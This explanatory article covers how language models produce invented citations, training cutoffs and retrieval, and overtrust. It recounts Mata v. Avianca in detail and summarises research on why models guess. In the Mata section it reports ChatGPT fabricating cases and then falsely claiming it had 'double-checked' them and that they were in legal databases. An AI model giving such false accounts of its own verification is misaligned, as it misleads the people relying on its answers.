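# Knowledge cutoffs and misplaced trust in language models: why people accept invented citations

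## How a language model writes a citation, and what its training cutoff is

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People often ask them for sources, such as a court decision that supports an argument or a paper that backs a medical claim. Many of the sources in the answers are real, but others do not exist and appear in the same format and tone. People have repeated these invented citations in court filings, research papers and conversation. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers in 2023 over court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

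Specialists use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Only some hallucinated sources fit a common explanation, that the model is out of date and has to make up whatever came after its training ended. A model can also produce a false reference to a decision from 1987, decades before its training ended, because little about that decision appeared in the training text. Neither failing does much harm until a reader mistakes the answer for the result of a search. These three problems have different causes and remedies.

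### Predicting the next word

Developers begin with a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model takes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this an enormous number of times. In symbols, the model computes P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, and training reduces the sum of −log P over the whole body of text.

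In the blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) calls the product of this first stage a massive "auto-complete" model. Developers then train it further on smaller amounts of specialised, high-quality text, and finally shape it into an assistant that has a consistent manner and can use tools.

To answer a question, the trained model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A reply of several hundred words takes at least several hundred such steps. The model generates a citation the same way it generates the sentence around it.

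The model does not consult a source at any point in this procedure. Its parameters hold statistical traces of which words tend to follow which, rather than documents it can open. If a passage appeared very often in the training text, these traces can be strong enough for the model to reproduce it word for word. *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), the US Supreme Court decision against school segregation, appears in so many books and judgments that a model will usually get its numbers right. An ordinary trial-court ruling from the same decade may have appeared only twice, or never. The model still has a most probable next token when it cites such a ruling, and the usual ways of training and grading models reward guessing more than leaving the answer blank.

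Developers measure how often this goes wrong. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, tested its models without web access on factual questions from 41 subjects. It counted correct answers, false answers and abstentions, where a model declines to answer instead of guessing. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more false ones, so it must have abstained less often. Anthropic still scored it above Sonnet 5 after weighing correct answers against false ones. A model can therefore gain knowledge and still make more false statements if it guesses when it should abstain.

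### The parts of a legal citation

The judge's decision in the New York case has a real citation, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). American lawyers use a citation like this to find the decision it refers to.

| Part | Meaning | What it takes to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* | The parties: Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca | The pattern is easy; the actual names need recall |
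| 678 | The volume | Exact recall |
| F. Supp. 3d | The reporter, a published series of court decisions: here the *Federal Supplement*, third series, which covers mainly federal trial courts | One of a modest number of standard abbreviations |
| 443 | The page on which the decision begins | Exact recall |
| S.D.N.Y. | The court: the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York | Often follows from the question |
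| 2023 | The year of the decision | Often easy to guess roughly |

The order of the parts in a case citation rarely varies, and court opinions contain many citations, so a model learns the format easily. Party names are also easy to imitate, because a surname, "v." and a company name are enough. If the question concerns an injury on a flight, an airline's name becomes a likely next token.

No one could work out the numbers 678 and 443 from Roberto Mata, Avianca or the law of air travel, because they are only the volume and page where a publisher printed the decision. The series had reached at least 678 volumes by then, and a volume usually runs to more than a thousand pages, so there are well over half a million combinations of volume and page. A model can narrow this down somewhat, because volumes come out in order and a volume in the 600s fits a decision from 2023. If it narrowed the choice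 to sixty volumes but had learned nothing about the page, it would hit the right pair about once in 60,000 tries.

The model still predicts a number after "678 F. Supp. 3d" when training left no strong trace of the right one. The probability then spreads over many numbers that would all look acceptable, and 843 is as convincing as 443. Because volume numbers follow a regular pattern, an invented citation may have a volume that suits its year, and a lawyer who checks one against the other will find no mismatch. Similarly, in references to scientific papers, a model can imitate author names and a journal title, but it needs exact recall to get the volume, the pages and the DOI (the string of characters that identifies an article online) right.

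### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff, or knowledge cutoff, is the date of the latest text in its training data. The cutoff is fixed because the model's parameters stop changing once training ends. A user can paste this morning's news into a conversation, and the model can use it there, but this doesn't change the parameters.

To move the cutoff date, the developer has to train again. This is expensive, and training a finished model on new text risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material damages what the model learned before. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers therefore make major updates rarely. A model keeps its cutoff until a later release replaces it, and the new release normally has a new name. Anthropic's *Models overview* (May 2026 version) describes each of the company's model names as a fixed snapshot.

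Anthropic's current *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model. Anthropic announced its release on 9 November 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 on its specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*. That model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026 with a cutoff of 18 May, according to a software directory entry, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Even the newest models were therefore about four to six months out of date at release, and the gap grows for as long as they stay in use.

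A single cutoff date can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's May 2026 overview listed both a "training data cutoff", the end of the whole range of text, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date was February 2025 and the training date was July 2025. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, both dates were June 2026, according to the model's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's public help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists one date per model, but not always the same kind. The date for Haiku 4.5 is the end of the training data, while the date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches the reliable date, five months before the training data ended. A user who wants to know whether a model covers a particular month may need to check which date the developer means.

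Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4, an xAI model, the reply was November 2023. xAI had stated November 2024, and the researchers' tests with questions about news events also pointed to late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, gave September 2021, although OpenAI had declared a date in 2024. A model has no access to its own training records unless someone supplies the date, so its reply is predicted text like any other.

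A model cannot have memorised a citation that first appeared after its training cutoff, and it may still get earlier ones wrong. A model whose training ended in 2021 cannot have learned the citation for a 2023 decision. One whose training ended in June 2026 may well reproduce the *Mata* citation correctly, because lawyers and journalists have written about the case so often, but still get an obscure ruling from the 1980s wrong.

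### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents from a database or the web and giving them to the model before it answers. The software turns the user's question into a search query, which the model often writes, and a search engine or database returns documents. The software then copies passages from them into the model's input, next to the question, and the model predicts its answer as before. The parameters do not change, but if one of those passages contains "678 F. Supp. 3d 443", the model can copy the numbers, which is far easier than recalling them.

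Retrieval lets a model answer questions about events after its cutoff and makes invention less likely, but does not rule it out. The search may return poor or incomplete material, and the model may misstate what it receives. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that a model with a search system may fail to recognise that the right answer depends on the date. It may then run no search and answer from its parameters alone.

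Users often can't easily tell whether a model has searched the web. Search is a separate component. OpenAI lists it among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that an administrator can disable web search for a whole organisation. Two people can therefore use a model of the same name, one with search and one without. Where search is available, the model commonly uses it for some questions and not for others, but someone who saw the service search yesterday has some reason to assume that it did so today. Many services show links or a short notice after a search, which helps, but one answer can combine a paragraph based on a web page with a court decision that the model reconstructed from its training, both in the same typeface and the same confident prose.

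### Kinds of citation error

An invented citation is a reference to a source that does not exist. One made-up example is "*Harlow v. Meridian Airways*, 512 F. Supp. 3d 1187 (S.D.N.Y. 2021)". It has every part of a real citation, but no court decided such a case. This is the easiest kind of citation error to catch, because anyone who searches a legal database for the decision will not find it.

In a false attribution, the source is real but doesn't contain the quotation or point credited to it. For example, it would be a false attribution to cite *Mata v. Avianca* for a rule that lawyers may never use language models, because the judge set no such rule. A quick search wouldn't reveal the error, since the case exists and the names and page are right. Only someone who reads the decision will notice. Checking a citation therefore requires finding the source independently of the model and reading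 it to see whether it supports the claim.

An outdated source is real and once supported the point, but no longer does because of later events. For example, *Roe v. Wade*, 410 U.S. 113 (1973), can no longer be cited as current law on abortion in the United States, because the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, the model relied on older and less protective American standards. It did not mention that the European Union had made this value its limit in February 2024, and it expressed no doubt about whether its information was current. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to check what has happened since the source was published, because the source itself will not reveal it.

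The training cutoff leads directly to outdated sources, because a model without retrieval cannot take later rulings or regulations into account. It can also lead to an invented citation when a user asks for a decision too recent to be in the training text. But models also invent citations and misattribute quotations about subjects from well before the cutoff, and a later cutoff would not by itself prevent that.

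### Overtrust and overreliance

Overtrust is confidence in a system's answers that exceeds their accuracy. It is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a reader feels 95 per cent sure of each of twenty citations and only twelve exist, the reader's confidence exceeds the list's accuracy by 35 percentage points. The same confidence would be well calibrated if nineteen of the twenty were real.

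Overreliance is acting on a system's answer when it is wrong, whatever one believes about it. It often accompanies overtrust, but either can occur alone. A lawyer with a deadline that evening may file a citation despite suspecting that it is false, while a student may firmly believe in a paper that does not exist and never use it. The two problems need different remedies. A warning that models make up sources may correct the student's belief, but the lawyer already doubts the citation and lacks the time or the will to check it.

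A court filing that cites an invented decision proves that somebody relied on the citation. It is much harder to establish how confident that person felt, because the evidence is usually what they tell the judge afterwards, when they have a reason to claim an honest mistake rather than admit they ignored a suspicion. Experiments can measure confidence better, since researchers can ask people how sure they are before revealing which answers were wrong.

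## Mata v. Avianca: six invented court decisions in 2023

On 27 August 2019 a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawsuit over the injury drew notice because his lawyers supported it with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023 reconstructs what the lawyers did from their sworn statements, the ChatGPT log and their testimony at a hearing. The account is detailed enough to trace one lawyer's trust in the chatbot from the first question to the admission about three months later.

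### A lawsuit filed too late

Mata's lawyer, Peter LoDuca, gave the history of the claim in *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023). Mata first sued in a New York state court in July 2020. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which under American law brought an automatic stay, a freeze on lawsuits against the company. The two sides agreed to drop the suit in January 2022, after Avianca had left bankruptcy, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022. Avianca moved the new suit to the federal court in Manhattan and, in January 2023, asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had sued too late.

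The Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers injuries on international flights, gives a passenger two years to sue. Mata's two years ran out in August 2021, about five months before the second suit. New York law allows three years for negligence claims, so he would have been in time under state law. His lawyers could argue that New York's limit applied, or that the bankruptcy stay had "tolled" (paused) the treaty's limit.

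The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York had already rejected Mata's second argument in a real case, *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014). A passenger had sued American Airlines after more than two years and pointed to the airline's bankruptcy. The court held that the bankruptcy stay had not extended his time to sue. There may have been no federal decisions in Mata's favour to find.

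### From "argue that" to "show me more cases"

Steven A. Schwartz, a colleague of LoDuca's at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did all the legal work. He had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and by his own lawyers' account was "completely unfamiliar" with the bankruptcy question. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. It used a cheaper service, Fastcase, with a subscription that gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz tried Fastcase first and found nothing useful.

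Schwartz explained how he had used ChatGPT in a declaration of 6 June 2023, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy quoted at length in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. He had heard about ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from articles, but had never used it for work. He took it for a very sophisticated search engine that answered in ordinary language from publicly available information. At the hearing he called it "like a super search engine", and according to Fortune (2023), he told the judge he thought the cases came from a source he couldn't access himself.

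He first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. The answer described the treaty, time limits and bankruptcy stays in general terms, said that the outcome depended on the country where the passenger sues, and then stated that a bankruptcy filing pauses the time limit. It cited no decisions. A language model predicts text that fits the instruction, which in this case was to argue one side. A search engine given the same words would have looked for pages on the subject, including pages that reached the opposite conclusion.

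Schwartz then narrowed his requests, as he would have done in a legal database. He told ChatGPT to "provide case law in support", asked for "specific holdings in federal cases" in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and followed up with "show me more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". Schwartz had worded all these prompts as if such decisions existed, and in the prompts that Castel quoted, he never asked for decisions that went the other way.

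Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for the decisions themselves. Each time, it gave him what it labelled a "brief excerpt", with a case caption, some legal analysis and further citations. He assumed that it was picking out the passages relevant to his query, and he conceded in June that he should have been more sceptical. He never had the full text of any decision and quoted only from the excerpts.

### The filing of 1 March

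LoDuca signed the resulting ten-page document, declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true, and filed it with the court on 1 March 2023. Its bankruptcy argument relied mainly on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The quoted passage was exactly what Mata needed, because in it the court answers "We agree" to passengers who argue that a bankruptcy stopped the treaty's time limit from running.

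The other five invented decisions were *Shaboon*, *Petersen*, *Martinez*, *Durden* and *Miller*. The six carried dates from 1999 to 2019, all before the model's training cutoff. A seventh decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, had the name of a real 1996 Supreme Court case, but the court, year and citation were wrong and the reasoning was invented. The usual count of six leaves out *Zicherman* because it covers only decisions whose supposed text the lawyers later gave the judge, and they could not produce one for that case.

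The filing also cited some real decisions. Castel found that only one, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, fully supported the point the lawyers cited it for, and that another did so in part. The lawyers had falsely attributed points to the rest.

Some of the problems were visible in the text itself. LoDuca's filing describes *Shaboon*, from Illinois, and *Petersen*, from the District of Columbia, in two long sentences each, and the wording is nearly identical. The main difference is that the passenger sued in a state court in Illinois in one description and "in Washington" in the other. The District of Columbia is not a state, and the supposed text of *Petersen* confuses it with the state of Washington.

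### The invented Varghese decision

The text of *Varghese* that ChatGPT supplied looks like an appeals court decision at first sight. It has a docket number, which courts use to identify a case, and it names three real judges. Adalberto Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but Patrick Higginbotham sits on the Fifth. The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to a different case, *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. When Castel's court asked, the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

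The citation was 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints federal appeals decisions. That page is in the middle of a decision by another court. Castel also looked up the other federal citations, and his findings show which parts of a citation the model could imitate.

| Invented decision | Citation given | Decision actually printed there | What the invention got right |
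|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese* | 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from page 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) | Year |
| *Miller* | 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from page 352 (3d Cir. 1999) | Year |
| *Zicherman* | 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from page 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) | Year and court |
| *Petersen* | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, from page 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | Year, court and first page |
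| *Holliday*, cited inside *Varghese* | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, from page 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Year, court and first page |

The year fits the volume in every row, and two of the five citations give the first page of a real decision by the right court. Those two page matches may be chance, since a volume holds many decisions.

The contents of the invented decisions were much worse than their form. *Varghese* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes one by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, apparently as a tactic after losing in the lower court, but a few paragraphs later the bankruptcy is under Chapter 13, a different procedure. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. Some quotation marks never close, and the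 text breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

*Varghese* also cites other decisions. Castel examined twelve of them and found that four did not exist. Another two, including *Zicherman*, had the names of real cases but did not exist as cited. The remaining six, including one about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, were real and correctly cited, but they did not contain the quoted words or had nothing to do with the point. A reader who checked only the names and numbers of these twelve citations could have confirmed half of them.

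The other texts had similar flaws. *Petersen* cites itself as a precedent. *Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to a real 1991 crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also mentions a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy, of which Castel found no public record.

### Four warnings

At the hearing, Castel asked Schwartz what he had found when he looked for the full *Varghese* decision. "I couldn't find it," Schwartz said. He knew of free websites where anyone can read a decision by entering its citation. Castel noted that the answer did not make clear when Schwartz had searched. He may have looked before the 1 March filing, or only before submitting the supposed texts in April. Either way, he submitted the text of *Varghese* without telling the judge that he had failed to find the decision.

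The second warning came on 15 March, when Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. They listed seven decisions by name and put each in quotation marks to set them apart from real ones. They wrote that they could locate neither *Varghese* "nor any case bearing any resemblance to it". The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) reproduced this passage in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*.

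Schwartz testified that after reading this reply he still thought ChatGPT had a source for the decision: "Maybe it's unpublished." He also thought that there might have been an appeal, or that the text was hard to find. None of these guesses fits a decision with a *Federal Reporter* citation, because the citation means that a publisher has printed the decision, and a later appeal would not remove it from the volume. Schwartz told Judge Castel that he had taken "F.3d" to mean "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe this of a litigator with some 30 years' experience, and moments later Schwartz agreed that it meant the third series of the *Federal Reporter*.

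Schwartz thought of ChatGPT as a search engine with a very wide reach, which may explain why he did not heed the first warning. If ChatGPT searched a larger collection than Fastcase, a case missing from Fastcase would prove little. If he was 95 per cent sure at the start that *Varghese* was real, and his limited subscription would have missed a real federal decision half the time, he should still have been about 90 per cent sure after one failed search. But lawyers for an airline, with a full database and every reason to look, would very rarely miss a published appeals decision. If they missed one in a hundred, their failure to find the case should have cut his confidence to about 9 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but with any plausible numbers the reply of 15 March should have changed his mind.

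Even the Fastcase search was more informative than Schwartz acknowledged. He later submitted the text of eight decisions, two of which came from Fastcase. Six of the eight were invented, so the two from Fastcase must have been the real ones. One of them was a federal appeals decision from 1987, which shows that his subscription did return some federal cases.

The third warning was a pair of court orders. Castel's own search had also failed, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions or lose the case. Schwartz testified that he thought the court had searched for the cases and not found them. He then went back to ChatGPT and asked it for copies. In his declaration, he said he could have gone to a bar association library or a colleague with a Westlaw or Lexis account, but that this had not occurred to him.

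This led to a second sworn document, LoDuca's *Affidavit* (2023), dated 25 April. In it, LoDuca stated that six of the attached opinions might be incomplete and were "only what is made available by online database". He did not name the database. In paragraph 3, he admitted that he could not locate *Zicherman*, "which was cited by the Court in Varghese". Willison noticed that the first five attachments were scanned screenshots in which a button from ChatGPT's interface was still visible.

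A day later Avianca's lawyers wrote to the judge again. They had not found *Varghese* or *Miller* on Westlaw, and the docket numbers on the two texts had led them to other cases. In his *Order to Show Cause* of 4 May, Castel (2023) described "an unprecedented circumstance" and told LoDuca to explain why he should not face a sanction, a penalty for misconduct. The lawyers did not admit that the decisions came from ChatGPT until 25 May.

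### A signature on trust

LoDuca had signed both documents because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, but he had written neither. He told Judge Castel he had checked the first for flow and large grammatical errors. Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, reported from the courtroom that Castel asked LoDuca whether he had read any of the cited cases, and then whether he had done anything to make sure they existed. LoDuca answered no to both questions.

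LoDuca had belonged to that court's bar since 1989, according to Inner City Press's notes of his testimony at the hearing. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court. When Avianca's reply arrived, LoDuca forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz took the April affidavit to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away, where LoDuca looked it over and signed it. Schwartz also notarized the oath, and the certificate gave the month as January instead of April.

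Schwartz swore that LoDuca did not know how he had done the research, so LoDuca's mistake was to trust a colleague rather than a chatbot. He would have had no reason to apply a warning about ChatGPT to this filing. Yet by signing it, he assured the judge and the opponent that a lawyer admitted to that court stood behind the citations. The invented cases therefore reached them with the backing of two experienced lawyers, neither of whom had seen a full decision.

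### Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real

Screenshots from Schwartz's phone show that he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The reply contained an apology for earlier confusion and a statement that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked whether the other cases were fake. Mind Matters (2023) printed the answer, which was that they were real and "can be found in reputable legal databases".

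The chatbot had not double-checked the citation and, as Willison pointed out, could not do so. It generated its reply as a likely continuation of the conversation, just as it had generated the citation, so a second answer from the same model is not an independent check.

Schwartz gave the court two accounts of this exchange. In *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023), filed on 25 May, he attached the screenshots and wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". The screenshots are undated, and Castel read the passage as strongly suggesting that Schwartz had asked before at least one of the two filings and that the answer had misled him. In the declaration of 6 June, Schwartz said that he asked only after the order of 4 May. He said that by then he "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and that the chatbot's insistence that the case was real confirmed his suspicion that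 it answered without regard for the truth.

The two accounts cannot both be right, and in neither did the lawyer fully believe in the case and act on that belief. If he asked before filing, he already doubted the case enough to check. If he asked in May, the reassurance did not lead him to file anything, because the court already had both documents. Popular retellings tend to follow the first version. Mind Matters, for instance, concluded that the lawyer believed ChatGPT's answer, although he later said he did not.

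### Why the judge found bad faith

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who submits a paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. This duty lasts as long as the lawyer relies on the paper. If the opponent asks for a sanction, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, after which the court can penalize unreasonable conduct. Judge Castel acted on his own initiative in this case, so the lawyers had no such period and a sanction required "subjective bad faith". Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would have been merely unreasonable, so carelessness alone would not have justified a sanction.

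Castel relied on the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats people as knowing a fact if they were aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine does not apply to someone who actually believed the opposite, so the finding depended on what Schwartz believed. Schwartz said that until May he "could not fathom" that ChatGPT could produce several fictitious cases. Castel called this claim "highly dubious" and rejected it. Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, had gathered from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either, and had himself been unable to find *Varghese* or *Zicherman*.

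False statements to the court counted against both lawyers. Schwartz said in his May affidavit that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but he conceded at the hearing that his only other research had been a failed attempt to use Fastcase. LoDuca asked for more time in April, saying he was on vacation, when he knew that Schwartz was the one who was away. Castel found that this lie had helped to conceal Schwartz's role. He also held that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the first filing without any inquiry.

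The firm disagreed. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, it called the episode a "good-faith mistake" by people who did not believe that a piece of technology could make up cases. In May 2023, Willison had wondered whether the April texts were a deliberate cover-up. He could accept that the first citations were an honest error, but he found it surprisingly hard to make ChatGPT write out the full *Varghese* case without obvious warnings. The conversation log that Schwartz filed in June makes a cover-up less likely, at least as an explanation of how the text was produced, because it contains a plain request to see the court's opinion in *Varghese* and a reply that begins "Certainly!"

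### How confident was Schwartz?

Schwartz's claim that he believed the cases were real is plausible for the filing of 1 March. ChatGPT had been public for about three months, and he had never used it for work before. Knowingly citing false cases would also have made little sense, because opposing lawyers look up the decisions that an argument rests on. Castel found no motive of financial gain or personal animus. He also wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. He based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz on the affidavit of 25 April and the later statements, and did not find that Schwartz had known in March that the cases were invented.

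Even so, Schwartz may have searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it before he filed it on 1 March. If so, it is too strong to say that he had full confidence in the case even then, and the claim is harder still to defend from the middle of March. His "maybe" explanations are those of someone who has noticed that a case is missing and looks for a reason to carry on. He may have believed each of them to some degree, but he did not test any, although a visit to a library would have settled the matter.

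In the previous section's terms, the case began as overtrust, because Schwartz had a false idea of what ChatGPT was, and became overreliance when he continued to rely on it after the grounds for trust had gone. A better understanding of language models might have prevented the first filing. By April, he had reason to doubt the cases even without that understanding, because Avianca's lawyers and the court, who had better databases, had told him that the cases could not be found.

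How sure Schwartz felt on any given day remains unknown, partly because his account changed between May and June. He told the judge, "I continued to be duped by ChatGPT." Castel accepted that Schwartz's embarrassment and remorse were sincere, but not that he had kept believing until May that the cases were real.

### The penalty, and the fake decision in the databases

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata, and to every judge whom the invented opinions named as author, enclosing the sanctions decision and the April affidavit with its attachments. He did not require an apology, reasoning that a forced one would not be sincere. They apologised anyway, in letters to their client and seven judges that they filed with the court on 5 July, according to Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. On the day of the sanctions order, Castel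 also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late, holding that a bankruptcy stay cannot pause the treaty's time limit.

Even the lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm had hired to defend them listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, though they corrected the mistake themselves. Castel then attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as an appendix, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it as legal authority.

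Westlaw and Lexis added the court's opinion in *Mata* to their collections along with its appendix. A law librarian who was watching that week recalls in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that both services at first included the full text of the invented *Varghese* decision and turned its citations into live links. For a few days, a lawyer searching either database for the case could have found its text there, as ChatGPT had said. The publishers then added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image that can't be searched and has no linked citations.

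Both services now place a notice above opinions that discuss citations suspected of being invented. Their policy is not to link those citations, although each has occasionally linked a fake case to the real one printed at the same page. By June 2026, the Fifth Circuit was the only other court that had cited *Varghese*. It did so in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 decision disciplining another lawyer.

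## Why models guess a source instead of saying they do not know

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in 2023, the right answer was that it knew of none. Chatbots still had trouble giving that kind of answer in May 2025, when researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and date, all of them wrong. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. Kalai wrote his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, but in 2001 and under another title.

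Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, and the example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper traces such answers to two causes. Learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in one of the company's models that makes it decline to answer, and that a familiar name can switch off. The training cutoff plays little part here, since Kalai's dissertation appeared two decades before it. A question about events after the cutoff is the extreme case, because the training text cannot contain the answer.

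### Generating a statement and judging one

In the first stage of training, a model is trained on text that people wrote, with no labels to mark which statements are true. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a seemingly easier task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to classify a finished statement as valid or as an error. A model that generated only valid statements would give them high probabilities and false ones very low probabilities, so its probabilities could be used to classify statements. If a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones.

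To make this exact, the researchers take a set of plausible statements and split it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. They count "I don't know" as valid. They also assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which is generous to the model. Half the statements in the Is-It-Valid test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. For any model, it then follows that

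err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements in the set.
- δ (delta) concerns the statements that the model judges valid. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in real text.

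The proof first covers false statements that the model classifies as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The proof then covers valid statements that the model rejects. Suppose these make up 30 per cent of real text, and so 15 per cent of the test. If δ is small, about 30 per cent of the model's own output also consists of statements that each have a probability of at most 1/|E|. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest must be false.

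The lower limit can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model has to name a date. Of the 365 possible statements, one is true and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. Here δ is zero because the model judges no statement valid. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

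This model is perfectly calibrated because it gives every date a 1-in-365 chance, which is the correct probability as far as anyone could tell from the text. But when it has to generate a date, the reader sees only "30 September" and not its low probability. Ordinary training pushes models towards this kind of calibration. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it classifies as valid, scaling that total up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to keep the gap, δ, small.

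The volume and page of a court decision, like a person's birthday, cannot be inferred from a pattern. There are half a million possible combinations, so the correction |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is close to zero. Spelling and grammar do follow patterns, and models rarely get them wrong.

### Facts seen only once

No one can list the facts missing from a body of text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how common they are. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belonged to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20 per cent. Many one-off sightings suggest that many more species are still unseen.

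Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern would reveal. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. With at least 99 per cent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 for birthdays). The researchers sum this up by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The corrections lower the figure somewhat. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent, and with one million it is only about 8. The paper also describes a procedure whose error rate stays close to sr, so in this idealised setting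 the limit is nearly exact.

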